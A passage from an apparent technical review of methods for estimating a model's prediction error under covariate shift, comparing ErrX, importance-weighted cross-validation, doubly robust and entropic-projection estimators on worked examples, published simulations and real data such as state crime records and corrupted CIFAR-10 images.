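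ErrX needs no overlap between the training and target inputs, a claimed advantage over importance weighting. It gives an estimate even in the first small case, where the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the target inputs between 1 and 2. With 100 training cases, the trace is 14 and the estimate is 1.15. This would be about right if the true function were a straight line, but the actual error is 2.34. The training data contain no outcomes from the target range, so they cannot show that the estimate is too low.

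The same procedure works with other models and losses. For logistic regression, the artificial outcomes are 0s and 1s drawn with the fitted probabilities. The Lasso, which shrinks regression coefficients towards zero, needs an extra correction because refitting to artificial outcomes shrinks the coefficients a second time. Xu and Tibshirani either multiply the estimate by the ratio of the squared size of the original coefficients to that of the refitted ones, or generate the outcomes from a fit with less shrinkage. Both corrections address bias from shrinkage, not structure that the model family cannot express, so they wouldn't change the 1.59.

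### Importance-weighted cross-validation

The weighted cross-validation of Sugiyama and colleagues keeps the real outcomes. With q and p for the target and training input densities, and w(x) = q(x)/p(x) for the importance weight, the leave-one-out version is

$$\mathrm{IWCV}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)\big(y_j-\hat f_{-j}(x_j)\big)^2.$$

The proof that this is almost unbiased is short. The model $\hat f_{-j}$ does not depend on case j, so for a given $\hat f_{-j}$ the case is a fresh draw from P. Its expected contribution is

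$$\int \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f_{-j}(x))^2\mid x\big]\,p(x)\,dx=\int \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f_{-j}(x))^2\mid x\big]\,q(x)\,dx,$$

because p(x) cancels. The right-hand side is the target error of $\hat f_{-j}$. Averaging over cases and training sets gives the expected target error of a model trained on n − 1 cases, and "almost" refers only to the missing case.

Overlap makes the cancellation valid wherever target inputs fall, and covariate shift means that the expectation given x is the same in both populations. The argument does not depend on the model, the loss or the fitting method, so it holds even for a straight line fitted to a parabola. In the example, the estimate is centred on 9.5 at m = 2, apart from parameter uncertainty.

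Importance weighting increases variance, which Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge their proof does not address. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, n divided by the mean squared weight under P. For a target N(m, 1), the weight is exp(mx − m²/2) and its mean square is exp(m²). With n = 100, the effective sample size is 100/exp(m²), which is 78 at m = 0.5, 37 at m = 1 and 1.8 at m = 2.

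Even these figures are too optimistic for the example, because the squared errors are largest where the weights are largest. With the line fixed at x + 0.5, the standard deviation of the weighted estimate is 0.74 at m = 0.5, 3.3 at m = 1 and 86 at m = 2. At m = 1, a plain average of squared errors from three or four labelled target cases would be as precise as the weighted estimate, whereas the formula suggests it would take 37.

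At m = 2, the estimator is right on average because rare, very high estimates balance frequent low ones. Its estimates average 9.5, with a standard deviation of 86. Inputs above 2.5 contribute 7.7 of the 9.5, but 54% of training samples of size 100 contain no such input. In those samples the estimate averages about 1.8, hardly better than ErrX. In the others it can be very high, because a single case at x = 3 has a weight of 55 and typically adds about 9 to the estimate, and a case at x = 3.5 adds about 48.

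Analysts often compute the effective sample size from the observed weights, as the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. The result can be much too high. For a typical sample with no input above 2.5, it is about 13 instead of 1.8, because the sample lacks the inputs with the largest weights.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the weights, but in practice they are estimated from data. In one method, Sugiyama and colleagues fit a normal distribution to each set of inputs and divide the test density by the training density. Small errors in the fit then change the weights most in the tails. If the estimated standard deviation of the training inputs is 0.95 instead of 1, an ordinary error with 100 cases, the weight at x = 3 rises by 54%.

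### A criterion that compares linear models

A criterion from 2005, designed for linear regression, uses the weights differently. If $f^*$ is the best linear approximation under the target distribution, the outcomes differ from $f^*$ by something uncorrelated with every linear function there. The target error of a fixed linear model $\hat f$ is then

$$\mathrm{Err}_Q(\hat f)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat f(x)^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat f(x)f^*(x)]+\mathbb{E}_Q[y^2].$$

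The target inputs are enough to compute the first term. The criterion drops the last term because it is the same for every model and cannot affect a comparison. For the middle term, the analyst estimates $f^*$ by importance-weighted least squares, then corrects for using the same noisy outcomes in both fits. Xu and Tibshirani describe the result as an exact formula for linear models.

If the true function is linear, the weighted fit has no bias and the criterion is unbiased at any sample size, up to the dropped term. If the function is not linear, the weighted fit still converges to $f^*$, so the criterion is unbiased in the limit. At m = 2 its large-sample value is −21.25 for the fitted line and −29.25 for the best line, 3x − 1.5. The difference, 8, is the excess error from using the fitted line instead of the best one. But the criterion depends on a weighted fit with an effective sample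 size of 1.8, and it does not give the 9.5 on its own. Sugiyama and colleagues note that methods of this kind do not extend to classification, which was one reason for developing weighted cross-validation.

### Doubly robust estimators

Another approach is to model the loss directly. Let μ(x) be the expected squared error of the fitted line at input x, which in the example is 1 + 0.25(x² − 1)². The target error is the average of μ over the target inputs. An analyst can estimate μ by regressing squared errors on x, using labelled cases that were not used to fit the line, and then average the predictions over the target inputs, but the answer will be wrong if the regression is wrong.

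A doubly robust estimator corrects that average with importance weights:

$$\hat\psi=\frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_{\text{target}}\hat\mu(x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{\text{training}}\hat w(x_i)\big[L_i-\hat\mu(x_i)\big].$$

Here $n_Q$ is the number of target inputs, $L_i$ is the observed squared error of a labelled case and $\hat w$ is the estimated weight. If the analyst estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat w$ on separate data, the bias is

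$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-\hat w)(\hat\mu-\mu)\big].$$

This is zero if either estimate is exactly right. If both are slightly wrong, it is the product of two small errors and usually much smaller than either.

Ulichney and Coston derive an estimator of this kind for data in which some training outcomes are also missing. A hospital, for example, learns a laboratory result only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The estimator divides each weight by the estimated probability that the outcome was recorded, so if doctors test a quarter of the patients in a group, each tested patient's weight is multiplied by four. The bias still consists of products of errors. They prove that if each fitted component converges faster than n^(−1/4), the estimate is approximately normal around the true target error, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. This result provides ordinary confidence intervals,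 and flexible machine-learning methods can sometimes achieve the required rate.

The loss model can also be misspecified. Suppose the analyst in the example regresses the squared errors on x and x². The true loss is a fourth-degree polynomial, and its best quadratic approximation under P is x² + 0.5, which averages 5.5 over the target at m = 2. With exact weights, the correction term adds 4 on average, which brings the estimate to 9.5. If the analyst caps the weights at 10 to control their variance, the correction is −0.1 and the estimate is 5.4. The loss model and the weights are then both wrong, so the guarantee does not apply, although 5.4 is still closer to the truth than 2.4, the average result from capped weights alone.

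Under misspecification, the loss model and the weights are likely to have large errors together. The fitted line fits poorly at distant inputs where training cases are scarce, which is also where the loss model has to extrapolate and the weights are hardest to estimate. Double robustness doesn't remove the variance either. With exact weights and the quadratic loss model, the standard deviation at m = 2 is still about 73.

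The other failure occurs when the assumptions behind both components are false, as under conditional shift or when doctors order tests based on something that affects the outcome but is missing from the records. The training data then give the wrong loss even at plentiful inputs, so perfect estimates of μ and w under these assumptions would still produce the wrong error estimate. When Ulichney and Coston deliberately violated either assumption in simulated data, every estimator they compared became more biased as the violation grew.

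### Entropic projection

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid estimating the density ratio. They choose some features of the inputs, Φ(x), such as x and x², and look for weights on the training cases that make the weighted average of each feature equal its average over the target. Many sets of weights can do this. The method picks the one closest to equal weights, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution has the form

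$$\lambda_i=\frac{\exp(\xi^\top\Phi(x_i))}{\sum_j\exp(\xi^\top\Phi(x_j))},$$

where the vector ξ has one entry per feature and minimizes the convex function

$$\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i}e^{\xi^\top\Phi(x_i)}\right)-\xi^\top\hat\mu_Q,$$

with $\hat\mu_Q$ the target averages. The error estimate is the average loss on labelled cases under these weights. As in cross-validation, the cases should be ones that the model was not fitted to.

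A solution exists only if some weighted average of the training cases equals the target averages, which means the targets must lie inside the convex hull of the training features. To match x and x² at m = 2, the weights must produce a mean of 2 and a mean square of 5. About one training sample in four has no input large enough for this, and the method then matches the nearest attainable averages.

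Amoukou and colleagues use the model family to decide which features Φ to match. They call Φ "aligned" if the loss between any two members of the family is a linear combination of the features and a constant. For linear models with squared loss, the loss between two models is quadratic in the inputs, so matching first and second moments is enough. The average loss between any two linear models is then the same on the weighted training data as on the target.

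That is a statement about two lines, however, and the target error compares a line with the truth. Amoukou and colleagues cover the remaining distance with a term equal to the smallest combined error that any single model in the family can achieve on the weighted data and the target. Under covariate shift the term is zero if the family contains the true function, but no straight line can make it zero for a parabola. (Their general bound also requires a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, as absolute error does and squared error does not.)

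In the example, matching x and x² happens to work in large samples. Reweighting a normal distribution by the exponential of a quadratic gives another normal distribution, so the method recovers the exact importance weights and converges to 9.5. It can fail for other targets. If half of the target inputs lie very close to −1 and half very close to 1, their mean is 0 and their mean square is 1, as in the training data. The weights therefore stay equal and the estimate is 1.5, but the true error is about 1.0 because the line is nearly exact at both points.

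With small samples, the matching provides some protection that importance weighting lacks. Any weights that give x² an average of 5 also give 0.25(x² − 1)² an average of at least 4. For a sample with inputs between −2.5 and 2.5, importance weighting typically reports about 1.8, while entropic projection, if the matching is feasible, reports between 5.0 and 6.6, apart from noise in the outcomes. The higher estimate is still too low, but an analyst would see from it that something had changed.

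For general use on tabular data, Amoukou and colleagues match ten quantile bins of each input and of the model's predictions. This suits the decision trees in their main experiments, whose predictions are constant within regions, but it suits the example badly. If the bins are the deciles of the training inputs, the top bin starts at 1.28 and contains 76% of the target distribution, N(2, 1). The method can raise the total weight of the training cases in that bin, but those cases then stand in for target inputs that lie much further out. The estimate converges to 2.5.

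### The estimates side by side

The table shows what each method reports for four targets. The cross-validation, Cp and ErrX figures are for 100 training cases. The other estimates and the true errors are for the line x + 0.5. Estimating the line from 100 cases adds between 0.05 and 0.23 to the true error on average. The doubly robust row uses the quadratic loss model and weights capped at 10, and the entropic rows are large-sample values.

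| | N(0.5, 1) | N(1, 1) | N(2, 1) | N(1, 0.1²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True error** | 1.77 | 2.75 | 9.50 | 1.01 |
| Cross-validation | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Mallows's Cp | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| ErrX, either form | 1.53 | 1.55 | 1.59 | 1.53 |
| Importance-weighted CV, average | 1.77 | 2.75 | 9.50 | 1.01 |
| Importance-weighted CV, standard deviation | 0.74 | 3.3 | 86 | 0.59 |
| Effective sample size | 78 | 37 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
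| Doubly robust, both components imperfect | 1.77 | 2.53 | 5.39 | 1.11 |
| Entropic projection, matching x and x² | 1.77 | 2.75 | 9.50 | 1.01 |
| Entropic projection, matching deciles | 1.60 | 1.86 | 2.54 | 1.03 |

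## Simulations with a deliberately wrong model

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true function and so knows the target error that an estimate should match. Two groups have used simulations to test error estimates under covariate shift with a model they knew to be wrong, and their results seem to conflict. Sugiyama and colleagues found that importance-weighted cross-validation worked well, while Xu and Tibshirani found settings in which every estimate they tried was far off.

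### A straight line fitted to the sinc function

The wave-like curve in Sugiyama and colleagues' extrapolation example is sinc(x) = sin(πx)/(πx), and the outcomes include normal noise with standard deviation 1/4. The curve falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1, reaches its minimum of −0.22 near x = 1.4 and returns to 0 at x = 2. As before, the 150 training inputs come from N(1, 0.5²) and the target inputs from N(2, 0.25²).

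The best line has a slope of −0.64 for the training inputs, most of which lie where the curve is falling, and 0.38 for the target inputs, most of which lie where it is rising again. An analyst who ignores the shift therefore gets the direction of the relationship wrong for the target inputs.

Sugiyama and colleagues fitted the line by weighted least squares, with each importance weight raised to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares, and λ = 1 gives full importance weighting. Values in between accept some bias to reduce variance. An error estimate can guide the choice of λ, which has to be made without seeing target outcomes. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they computed ordinary and importance-weighted 10-fold cross-validation scores for values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each method, they kept the λ with the lowest score and recorded the target error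 of the resulting line.

| Basis for choosing λ | Mean target error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| True target error (best possible choice) | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| Importance-weighted cross-validation | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.356 | 0.086 |

The noise variance is 0.0625, so the lines chosen by weighted cross-validation were close to the best that any model could do. The lines chosen by ordinary cross-validation had more than four times the error.

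A large-sample calculation shows why ordinary cross-validation did so badly. Cross-validation estimates an error of 0.10 for the unweighted line and 0.67 for the fully weighted line, but their target errors are 0.35 and 0.06. It ranks the lines in the wrong order, and more data would not correct this. Least squares finds the line with the smallest squared error on the training distribution, so any line that fits the target better has a larger error on held-out training cases.

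These results concern the choice of λ, which is easier than estimating the error. Sugiyama and colleagues also plotted the estimates, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, against λ. The weighted averages followed the true error closely, while the ordinary ones were heavily biased. But these averages don't show the variation that an analyst with one training set would face. For the unweighted line, the weighted estimate is centred on 0.35 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. That is too noisy to report reliably as the model's error, but it is often good enough for choosing λ, because the good and bad lines differ so much and their estimates all rely on the same few heavily weighted cases.

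In this example, the method uses the true input densities. When Sugiyama and colleagues instead estimated the target density from 100 unlabelled inputs, they got similar results with slightly larger errors. They tried both a fitted normal distribution, which has the correct form here, and a kernel density estimate, which assumes no particular form.

The classification example has two inputs and 500 training cases. The boundary between the classes is vertical where the second input is positive and slanted where it is negative. About 2% of training inputs fall in the region where the boundary is slanted, compared with 84% of target inputs. The model is a linear classifier, so it can't represent the bend. The average misclassification rate was 0.108 with weighted cross-validation and 0.132 with ordinary cross-validation, compared with 0.090 for the best choice of λ. Weighting closed a little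 over half of the gap between ordinary cross-validation and the best choice, whereas in the sinc example it closed 97%.

### Least squares, lasso and logistic regression with altered features

Xu and Tibshirani tested ordinary cross-validation and the two forms of ErrX, which generates artificial outcomes from the fitted model. They ran each simulation first with a correct model, then with some of the features in the true function altered. Each training feature is drawn independently from N(0, 1), and the linear designs have 1,000 target inputs. The designs with covariate shift are as follows.

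| Fitting method | Training cases | Features | Target inputs | Noise SD | Alteration to the true function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 100 | 10 | N(2, 2) | 5 | One fifth of features made quadratic |
| Lasso | 100 | 50 | N(2, 2) | 8 | One tenth of features raised to the power 1.5 |
| Logistic regression with lasso penalty | 200 | 10 or 50 | N(3, 1) | – | About one fifth of features made quadratic |

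In the least-squares design, four of the 10 features have a coefficient of 2 and the rest have no effect. A smaller lasso simulation uses the same setup, and a larger one has 50 features, five of them active. The linear designs also have versions without shift, where the target inputs follow N(0, 1) and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. In these versions, Xu and Tibshirani made a third of the features quadratic for least squares and a fifth for the 50-feature lasso.

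Some details of the alterations are unclear. Xu and Tibshirani say they chose the least-squares alterations to change the test error by roughly 50–100%, but squaring two active features without rescaling would raise it from less than 50 to more than 700 under the shift, so they presumably rescaled the squares. They also do not explain how they raised negative inputs, half of the training values, to the power 1.5.

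### What the summary table measures

For the simulations under covariate shift, Xu and Tibshirani report the average difference between each estimate and the actual test error. An appendix gives the average absolute difference, in which overestimates and underestimates cannot cancel.

| | Least squares | Lasso, 10 features | Lasso, 50 features | Logistic, 10 features | Logistic, 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
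| **Average signed difference** | | | | | |
| Cross-validation | 0.766 | 0.452 | 0.481 | 0.453 | 0.541 |
| ErrX, direct | 0.0645 | −0.058 | −0.124 | 0.232 | 0.367 |
| ErrX, decomposition | 0.0655 | −0.0371 | −0.0569 | 0.109 | 0.225 |
| **Average absolute difference** | | | | | |
| Cross-validation | 0.766 | 0.457 | 0.481 | 0.453 | 0.549 |
| ErrX, direct | 0.466 | 0.402 | 0.340 | 0.329 | 0.485 |
| ErrX, decomposition | 0.465 | 0.391 | 0.328 | 0.329 | 0.480 |

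The signed differences in the table appear to be the true error minus the estimate, although Xu and Tibshirani define them earlier in the paper as the estimate minus the true error. Under their definition, the table would show cross-validation as too high in the least-squares design, but it must be too low there because it ignores the extra parameter uncertainty at distant target inputs. If the table does subtract the estimate from the true error, ErrX is slightly too low for least squares and slightly too high for the lasso.

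It is unclear from the caption whether the averages include the runs with altered features. The near-zero ErrX figures for least squares make sense only if the averages exclude those runs. As shown above, ErrX can reflect an omitted curve only as extra noise, so a curve that raised the target error by 50–100% would leave a much larger gap. The table is therefore best read as a comparison of estimators when the model is correct.

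The scale is also doubtful. According to the caption, the differences are fractions of the mean test error, which would put the cross-validation estimate for least squares 77% below the truth. The stated design implies a smaller gap. If the 2 in N(2, 2) is a standard deviation, the expected target error of a correct model is about 1.90σ² and 10-fold cross-validation gives about 1.13σ², a gap of 0.77σ², or 41% of the target error. If the 2 is a variance, the gap is 0.55σ², or 33%. The printed 0.766 closely matches the first gap in units of the noise variance, so Xu and Tibshirani probably divided the least-squares column by σ² and used a standard deviation of 2.

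None of this changes the ranking of the methods, but ErrX's advantage looks more modest in the absolute differences. In the least-squares column, ErrX's bias is less than a tenth of cross-validation's, but its typical miss is still about 60% as large. ErrX estimates an average over possible training outcomes, and the error of a single fitted model varies widely around that average when the target is far away. For logistic regression with 50 features, the typical miss falls only from 0.549 to about 0.48.

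### The runs with a wrong model

Xu and Tibshirani present the results for altered features as box plots with a brief description. In the least-squares simulations without shift, cross-validation was slightly more robust than ErrX. This fits the earlier result that model-based estimates miss some of the bias at fresh inputs. With shift, both methods had trouble, but ErrX still did better than cross-validation. The lasso results were similar.

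ErrX can keep an advantage over cross-validation here without detecting the omitted curve. Much of the target error comes from parameter uncertainty, because the target is far from the training data and 100 cases are few for estimating 10 coefficients. ErrX measures this uncertainty, but cross-validation does not. Suppose the omitted squares raise a target error of 1.90σ² by 50–100% and barely affect the training residuals. ErrX is then 33–50% too low, and cross-validation is 60–70% too low. With 10,000 training cases, this advantage would nearly vanish because both methods have the same large-sample limit.

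Every estimate failed in the logistic simulations with both shift and altered features. Xu and Tibshirani write of these simulations, in the sentence quoted earlier, that "Good performance under model misspecification is not a reasonable expectation", because the misspecification was "artificial and drastic", since it turned about a fifth of the features quadratic.

The alteration has a drastic effect because of where the inputs lie. A feature drawn from N(0, 1) is as likely to be negative as positive, so if only its square affects the outcome, the best coefficient for the feature itself is zero. On the target, the feature averages 3 and its square averages 10, so the square can dominate the true probabilities. ErrX can't account for this effect because it draws its artificial outcomes from a model that leaves the feature out.

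The quadratic features cannot account for the whole failure in the logistic simulations, because the direct form of ErrX already missed by 0.232 and 0.367 on average with a correct model. Xu and Tibshirani also made the problem harder by subsampling the training data so that one class was three times as common as the other. If they selected cases by label alone, starting from balanced classes, this changed the log-odds at every input by log 3, or about 1.1, so the design includes some conditional shift as well as covariate shift.

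### Why the two studies reach different results

The studies tested different estimators. Xu and Tibshirani mention that importance weighting works poorly when the training and target inputs overlap little, but their simulations do not include a weighted estimate. Every method they tried either ignores the target inputs or relies on the fitted model for the outcomes at those inputs. Such methods would also have failed in the sinc example. For the unweighted line, ErrX would give about 0.10, the same as ordinary cross-validation, when the true error is about 0.35.

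Importance-weighted cross-validation would not have helped in Xu and Tibshirani's simulations, because the training and test distributions overlap too little. The next table compares the importance weights in the designs. The mean squared weights are computed under the training distribution, and the logistic row does not account for the subsampling by label.

| Design | Largest weight | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size |
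|---|---|---|---|
| Sinc regression | 29 | 15 | 10 of 150 |
| Sugiyama and colleagues' classification example | No limit | About 6,800 | Below 1 of 500 |
| Xu and Tibshirani, least squares and lasso | No limit | Infinite | 0 of 100 |
| Xu and Tibshirani, logistic with 10 features | No limit | About 10³⁹ | Practically 0 of 200 |

In the sinc example, the target distribution is narrower than the training distribution, so the target density falls faster in the tails and the weights stay bounded. The largest weight occurs at x = 2.33. Only about eight of the 150 training inputs lie above 1.8, where 79% of the target inputs fall, but they provide real outcomes from that region.

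When the target is wider, the weights grow without limit in the tails. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias*, work through an example with a standard normal target and a training distribution centred on −1. The variance of the weights is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than 1/√2, or about 0.71. More generally, for normal inputs the target variance must be less than twice the training variance. Xu and Tibshirani's linear designs violate this condition whether the 2 in N(2, 2) is a variance or a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the ratio is exactly two, and the mean square of the weight for a single feature is already infinite:

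$$\int\frac{q(x)^2}{p(x)}\,dx\;\propto\;\int e^{-(x-2)^2/2+x^2/2}\,dx=\int e^{2x-2}\,dx=\infty.$$

If it is a standard deviation, the target variance is 4 and the integral diverges even faster.

The weighted estimate is unbiased even if its variance is infinite, and it would still converge as the sample grew, but the usual standard errors would be meaningless. For fitting, *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) gives a finite expected squared weight as a condition for an importance-weighted classifier to converge.

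With 100 training cases and 10 features, weighted cross-validation would usually give an estimate of about 1% of the true error or less. The weights average 1 in theory, but in a typical sample of that size they would average less than 0.01, because the cases that should carry almost all of the weight are too rare to appear. About 99% of target inputs lie farther from the centre of the training data than the most distant training case typically does. Dividing by the sum of the weights would avoid such tiny estimates, but one or two training cases would then determine most of the result.

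The logistic design has equal variances, so the weights have finite variance but still no upper limit. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) derives this for any two normal distributions with the same variance and different means. With a shift of 3 in one feature, the mean squared weight is e⁹, or about 8,100. Each further independent feature with the same shift multiplies it by e⁹ again, which gives e⁹⁰ for 10 features. A shift that looks manageable in a plot of one feature can therefore leave almost no overlap between the joint distributions.

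Weak overlap also affected Sugiyama and colleagues' classification example, where the effective sample size was below 1. Weighted cross-validation still improved the choice of λ on average, so a low effective sample size does not rule out useful comparisons between models. It is a more serious problem when the analyst wants to estimate the error itself.

### What the averages hide

In the quadratic example, the weighted estimate was usually too low and occasionally far too high. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) reports the same pattern. A simulation that gives only the average over repetitions would hide it.

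Kouw and colleagues simulated a two-input classification problem, drawing 50 training cases from a distribution that was shifted from the target and, in the cases of interest, narrower. They repeated this 100,000 times, using weighted cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalize large coefficients. In the 10% of data sets whose weights varied most, the chosen classifiers had much higher target error than they did across all data sets.

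Their remedy uses the fact that importance weights average exactly 1 under the training distribution. If the weights in a sample happen to average more than 1, the weighted error is probably too high as well, and an analyst can subtract part of the excess:

$$\hat R_\beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[w(x_i)L_i-\beta\,(w(x_i)-1)\big],$$

where $L_i$ is the held-out loss of case i. For any fixed β the correction averages zero, so it adds no bias. With the best β, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weights and the weighted losses. In practice the analyst estimates β from the same data, which introduces a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

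The correction made almost no difference on average across all data sets, but it prevented the deterioration on the worst 10%. It cannot make up for a complete lack of overlap. In the running example, the variance of the corrected estimate still diverges as the training distribution narrows, though more slowly.

### How far the design determines the result

Zhang and colleagues reran the sinc example with the milder curve sin(x)/x, using between 50 and 200 training cases and several noise levels. One of their two targets was the original N(2, 0.25²), so the importance weights were the same. On this target, fully weighted least squares performed poorly over 1,000 repetitions. The unweighted line fits this curve much better than the original, with a mean squared omitted structure on the target of about 0.008, compared with 0.285. The weights therefore had less bias to remove, while large weights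 still added variance to the fit. Ordinary least squares was competitive when the sample was small and the noise was high, but stronger weighting became more useful as the noise fell.

These results are about fitting, so they are not evidence that weighted error estimates failed, but they show how much a conclusion about weighting can depend on the researcher's choice of curve and noise. The same applies to a simulation in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022), with training inputs from N(0.8, 0.5²) and target inputs from N(0, 0.35²). It compares a misspecified quadratic model with a correctly specified cubic one. The cubic model did as well without weights as with them, in line with the theory that weighting matters when the model is wrong. But the target distribution is again narrower than the training distribution, and no weight exceeds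 about 18, so the simulation does not test weighting under poor overlap.

A simulation can show that a failure happens and, because the truth is known, what causes it. The sinc example shows that an error estimate can be useful even when the model is wrong, as long as some training outcomes come from the target region. Xu and Tibshirani's logistic example shows that an omitted curve can make several reasonable estimates fail together. Neither example shows how likely an analyst is to meet the same problem, because Sugiyama and colleagues chose a curve that changes direction just where the target region begins, and Xu and Tibshirani chose alterations large enough to have a visible effect. More repetitions would make each simulation's average more precise, but they would not show how often such curves and shifts occur in practice.

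## Evidence from real data, neural networks and language models

With real data, researchers don't choose how the model is misspecified, but they also don't know the true regression function. They can withhold the outcomes of some cases, estimate the model's error on those cases, and then compare the estimate with the actual error. If the two differ, the comparison does not show why. The model may miss a curve in the relationship between inputs and outcome, or that relationship may differ between the cases used to fit the model and the withheld cases.

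### State crime rates

Xu and Tibshirani tested their estimators on yearly crime records for US states from 1977 to 2014. The data have 1,887 entries, with 42 demographic variables as inputs and the violent crime rate as the outcome. They fitted a linear model with a lasso penalty to one part of the data, estimated its error on the other part, and repeated this over 200 splits for each of three ways of dividing the data:

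- random halves of the entries, regardless of state or year
- random halves of the states
- two clusters of states with similar inputs, to make the covariate shift as large as possible.

The table shows the mean squared gap between the estimated and actual errors. The ErrX column gives the best of four versions.

| Split | Cross-validation | ErrX | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random entries | 0.00593 | 0.00593 | None |
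| Random states | 0.572 | 0.415 | 27% |
| Clustered states | 0.904 | 0.561 | 38% |

Even the worst version of ErrX beat cross-validation on the last two splits, with gaps of 0.473 and 0.710. But the kind of split mattered far more than the estimator. Cross-validation's gap was almost 100 times larger when the data were split by random states instead of random entries. With about 37 entries per state, a random half of the entries contains nearly every state, often in years adjacent to the test entries, so splitting by entry mostly tests whether the model can fill in missing years.

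The result for random states is weak evidence about covariate shift because the states were split by chance, so both halves come from the same population. Xu and Tibshirani also kept each state's entries together in cross-validation, so its estimate should be roughly right on average. The gap of 0.572 is probably due mostly to chance, since each half has only about 25 states and one unusual state can change the error a lot. The clustered split is more informative because its two groups differ systematically.

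ErrX also underestimates the parameter uncertainty on these data, because it draws independent noise for every entry. A state whose crime rate is above the fitted value in one year is likely to be above it the next year too, so the state's 37 entries carry much less information than 37 separate cases.

Xu and Tibshirani also trained a model on six western states and tested it on each of the others. ErrX came closer to the actual error than cross-validation did in every test state. These 45 comparisons are weaker evidence than 45 independent ones would be, because they all share one fitted model and one cross-validation estimate. If that estimate was too low in every state, a moderately higher one would have been closer in all of them.

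Xu and Tibshirani suggest that the remaining gaps may arise because the relationship between demographics and crime changes from state to state. They also acknowledge that the model is misspecified, and their comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

### An omitted curve or an omitted variable

A changed relationship often means that a variable is missing from the data. If the model only omits a curve in the recorded inputs and overlap holds, an analyst can weight the training cases or add a term such as x², but neither remedy works for a variable that nobody recorded.

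Suppose that y = x + z + ε, where the noise ε has variance 1 and z is unrecorded. In the training data, z is independent of x and has mean 0 and variance 0.5. The line y = x then gives the average outcome at each x, so the model is well specified, and its error is 1.5, as in the quadratic example without shift. Now suppose that in the target the mean of z rises to 2, while its variance and the distribution of x stay the same. The error rises to 1 + 0.5 + 2² = 5.5. Because the distribution of x is unchanged, every importance weight is 1, so weighted cross-validation, ordinary cross-validation and ErrX all still give about 1.5.

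This is covariate shift if the analyst has recorded both x and z, since the outcome still depends on them in the same way. With only x recorded, it is conditional shift, because the average outcome at each x has risen by 2. In the crime data, z could be policing or the way states record violent crime.

Once target outcomes are available, an analyst can sometimes distinguish a misspecified model from a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The analyst fits a flexible model to both groups together and checks whether they still differ at the same inputs. If one curve fits both groups, the original model probably omitted that curve. If the groups differ, the relationship has changed. The check requires the groups' inputs to overlap, and the clustered split of the states was designed to reduce that overlap.

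### Brain signals and hospital records

A brain–computer interface turns electrical signals from a person's scalp into commands, for example by detecting whether the person is preparing to move the left or right hand. The signals drift between recording sessions, so a classifier trained in one session receives inputs with a different distribution in the next. Sugiyama and colleagues tested importance-weighted cross-validation on 14 such data sets from five people, each with 280 labelled training trials. They estimated the weights using unlabelled signals from the first half of the later session and measured the classifier's errors in the second half.

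As in their simulations, the task was to choose λ, the power to which a linear classifier raises the weights. Averaged over the 14 data sets, the misclassification rates were:

- 19.6% with no weighting
- 19.1% with λ chosen by ordinary cross-validation
- 18.9% with λ chosen by weighted cross-validation
- 18.2% with the best λ in hindsight.

Weighted cross-validation beat ordinary cross-validation on three of 14 data sets, each time by only one or two test trials, and tied on the other 11. It beat no weighting on five data sets and did worse on one. The best λ beat no weighting on eight data sets, but this comparison is biased because the best λ was chosen from 11 values using the test outcomes. Those values include zero, which is the same as no weighting, so the best λ could not have done worse.

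If the linear classifier were well specified and only the input distribution had shifted, weighting would bring no systematic benefit. The small gains therefore hint at misspecification, but they could also arise because the signals that accompany a given intention changed between sessions, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also compares only the classifiers that each method selected, not the accuracy of the error estimates.

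In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, weighting for covariate shift barely improved models trained at one hospital and used at another. These models generally did worse than models trained on the second hospital's own records. Adding four measures of socioeconomic status, which might have been the missing variables, also changed little. With good overlap, weighting should correct the error that covariate shift causes in a misspecified model, so this result suggests that the relationship between the predictors and readmission changed or that overlap was poor. At one hospital, however, a random forest trained elsewhere did nearly as well as one trained on the hospital's own records, apparently because readmission was easier to predict for its patients.

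### A neural network on corrupted images

Xu and Tibshirani also applied ErrX to a neural network that sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard data set, into ten classes. The target images were heavily corrupted. Corruption can break the covariate shift assumption because it leaves the labels unchanged. A photograph of a cat that is too blurred to recognize still has the label "cat", although its pixels no longer determine that label.

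To make sure that only the inputs changed, Xu and Tibshirani built a second version of the test:

1. They divided the training images at random into two parts and trained a first network on one of them.
2. They replaced the labels of the other part, and of the corrupted images, with random draws from the first network's predicted probabilities.
3. They trained a second network on the relabelled part, with the same architecture and the same starting point as the first.
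4. They estimated the second network's error on the relabelled corrupted images.

The relabelling makes the relationship between image and label identical in both populations. It also makes the second network nearly well specified, because the true probabilities now come from a network with the same architecture. Some setting of the second network's parameters would reproduce them exactly, even if training does not find it. This version therefore tests ErrX under covariate shift without misspecification. The version with the original labels may involve both misspecification and a changed relationship between image and label, and it cannot separate their effects.

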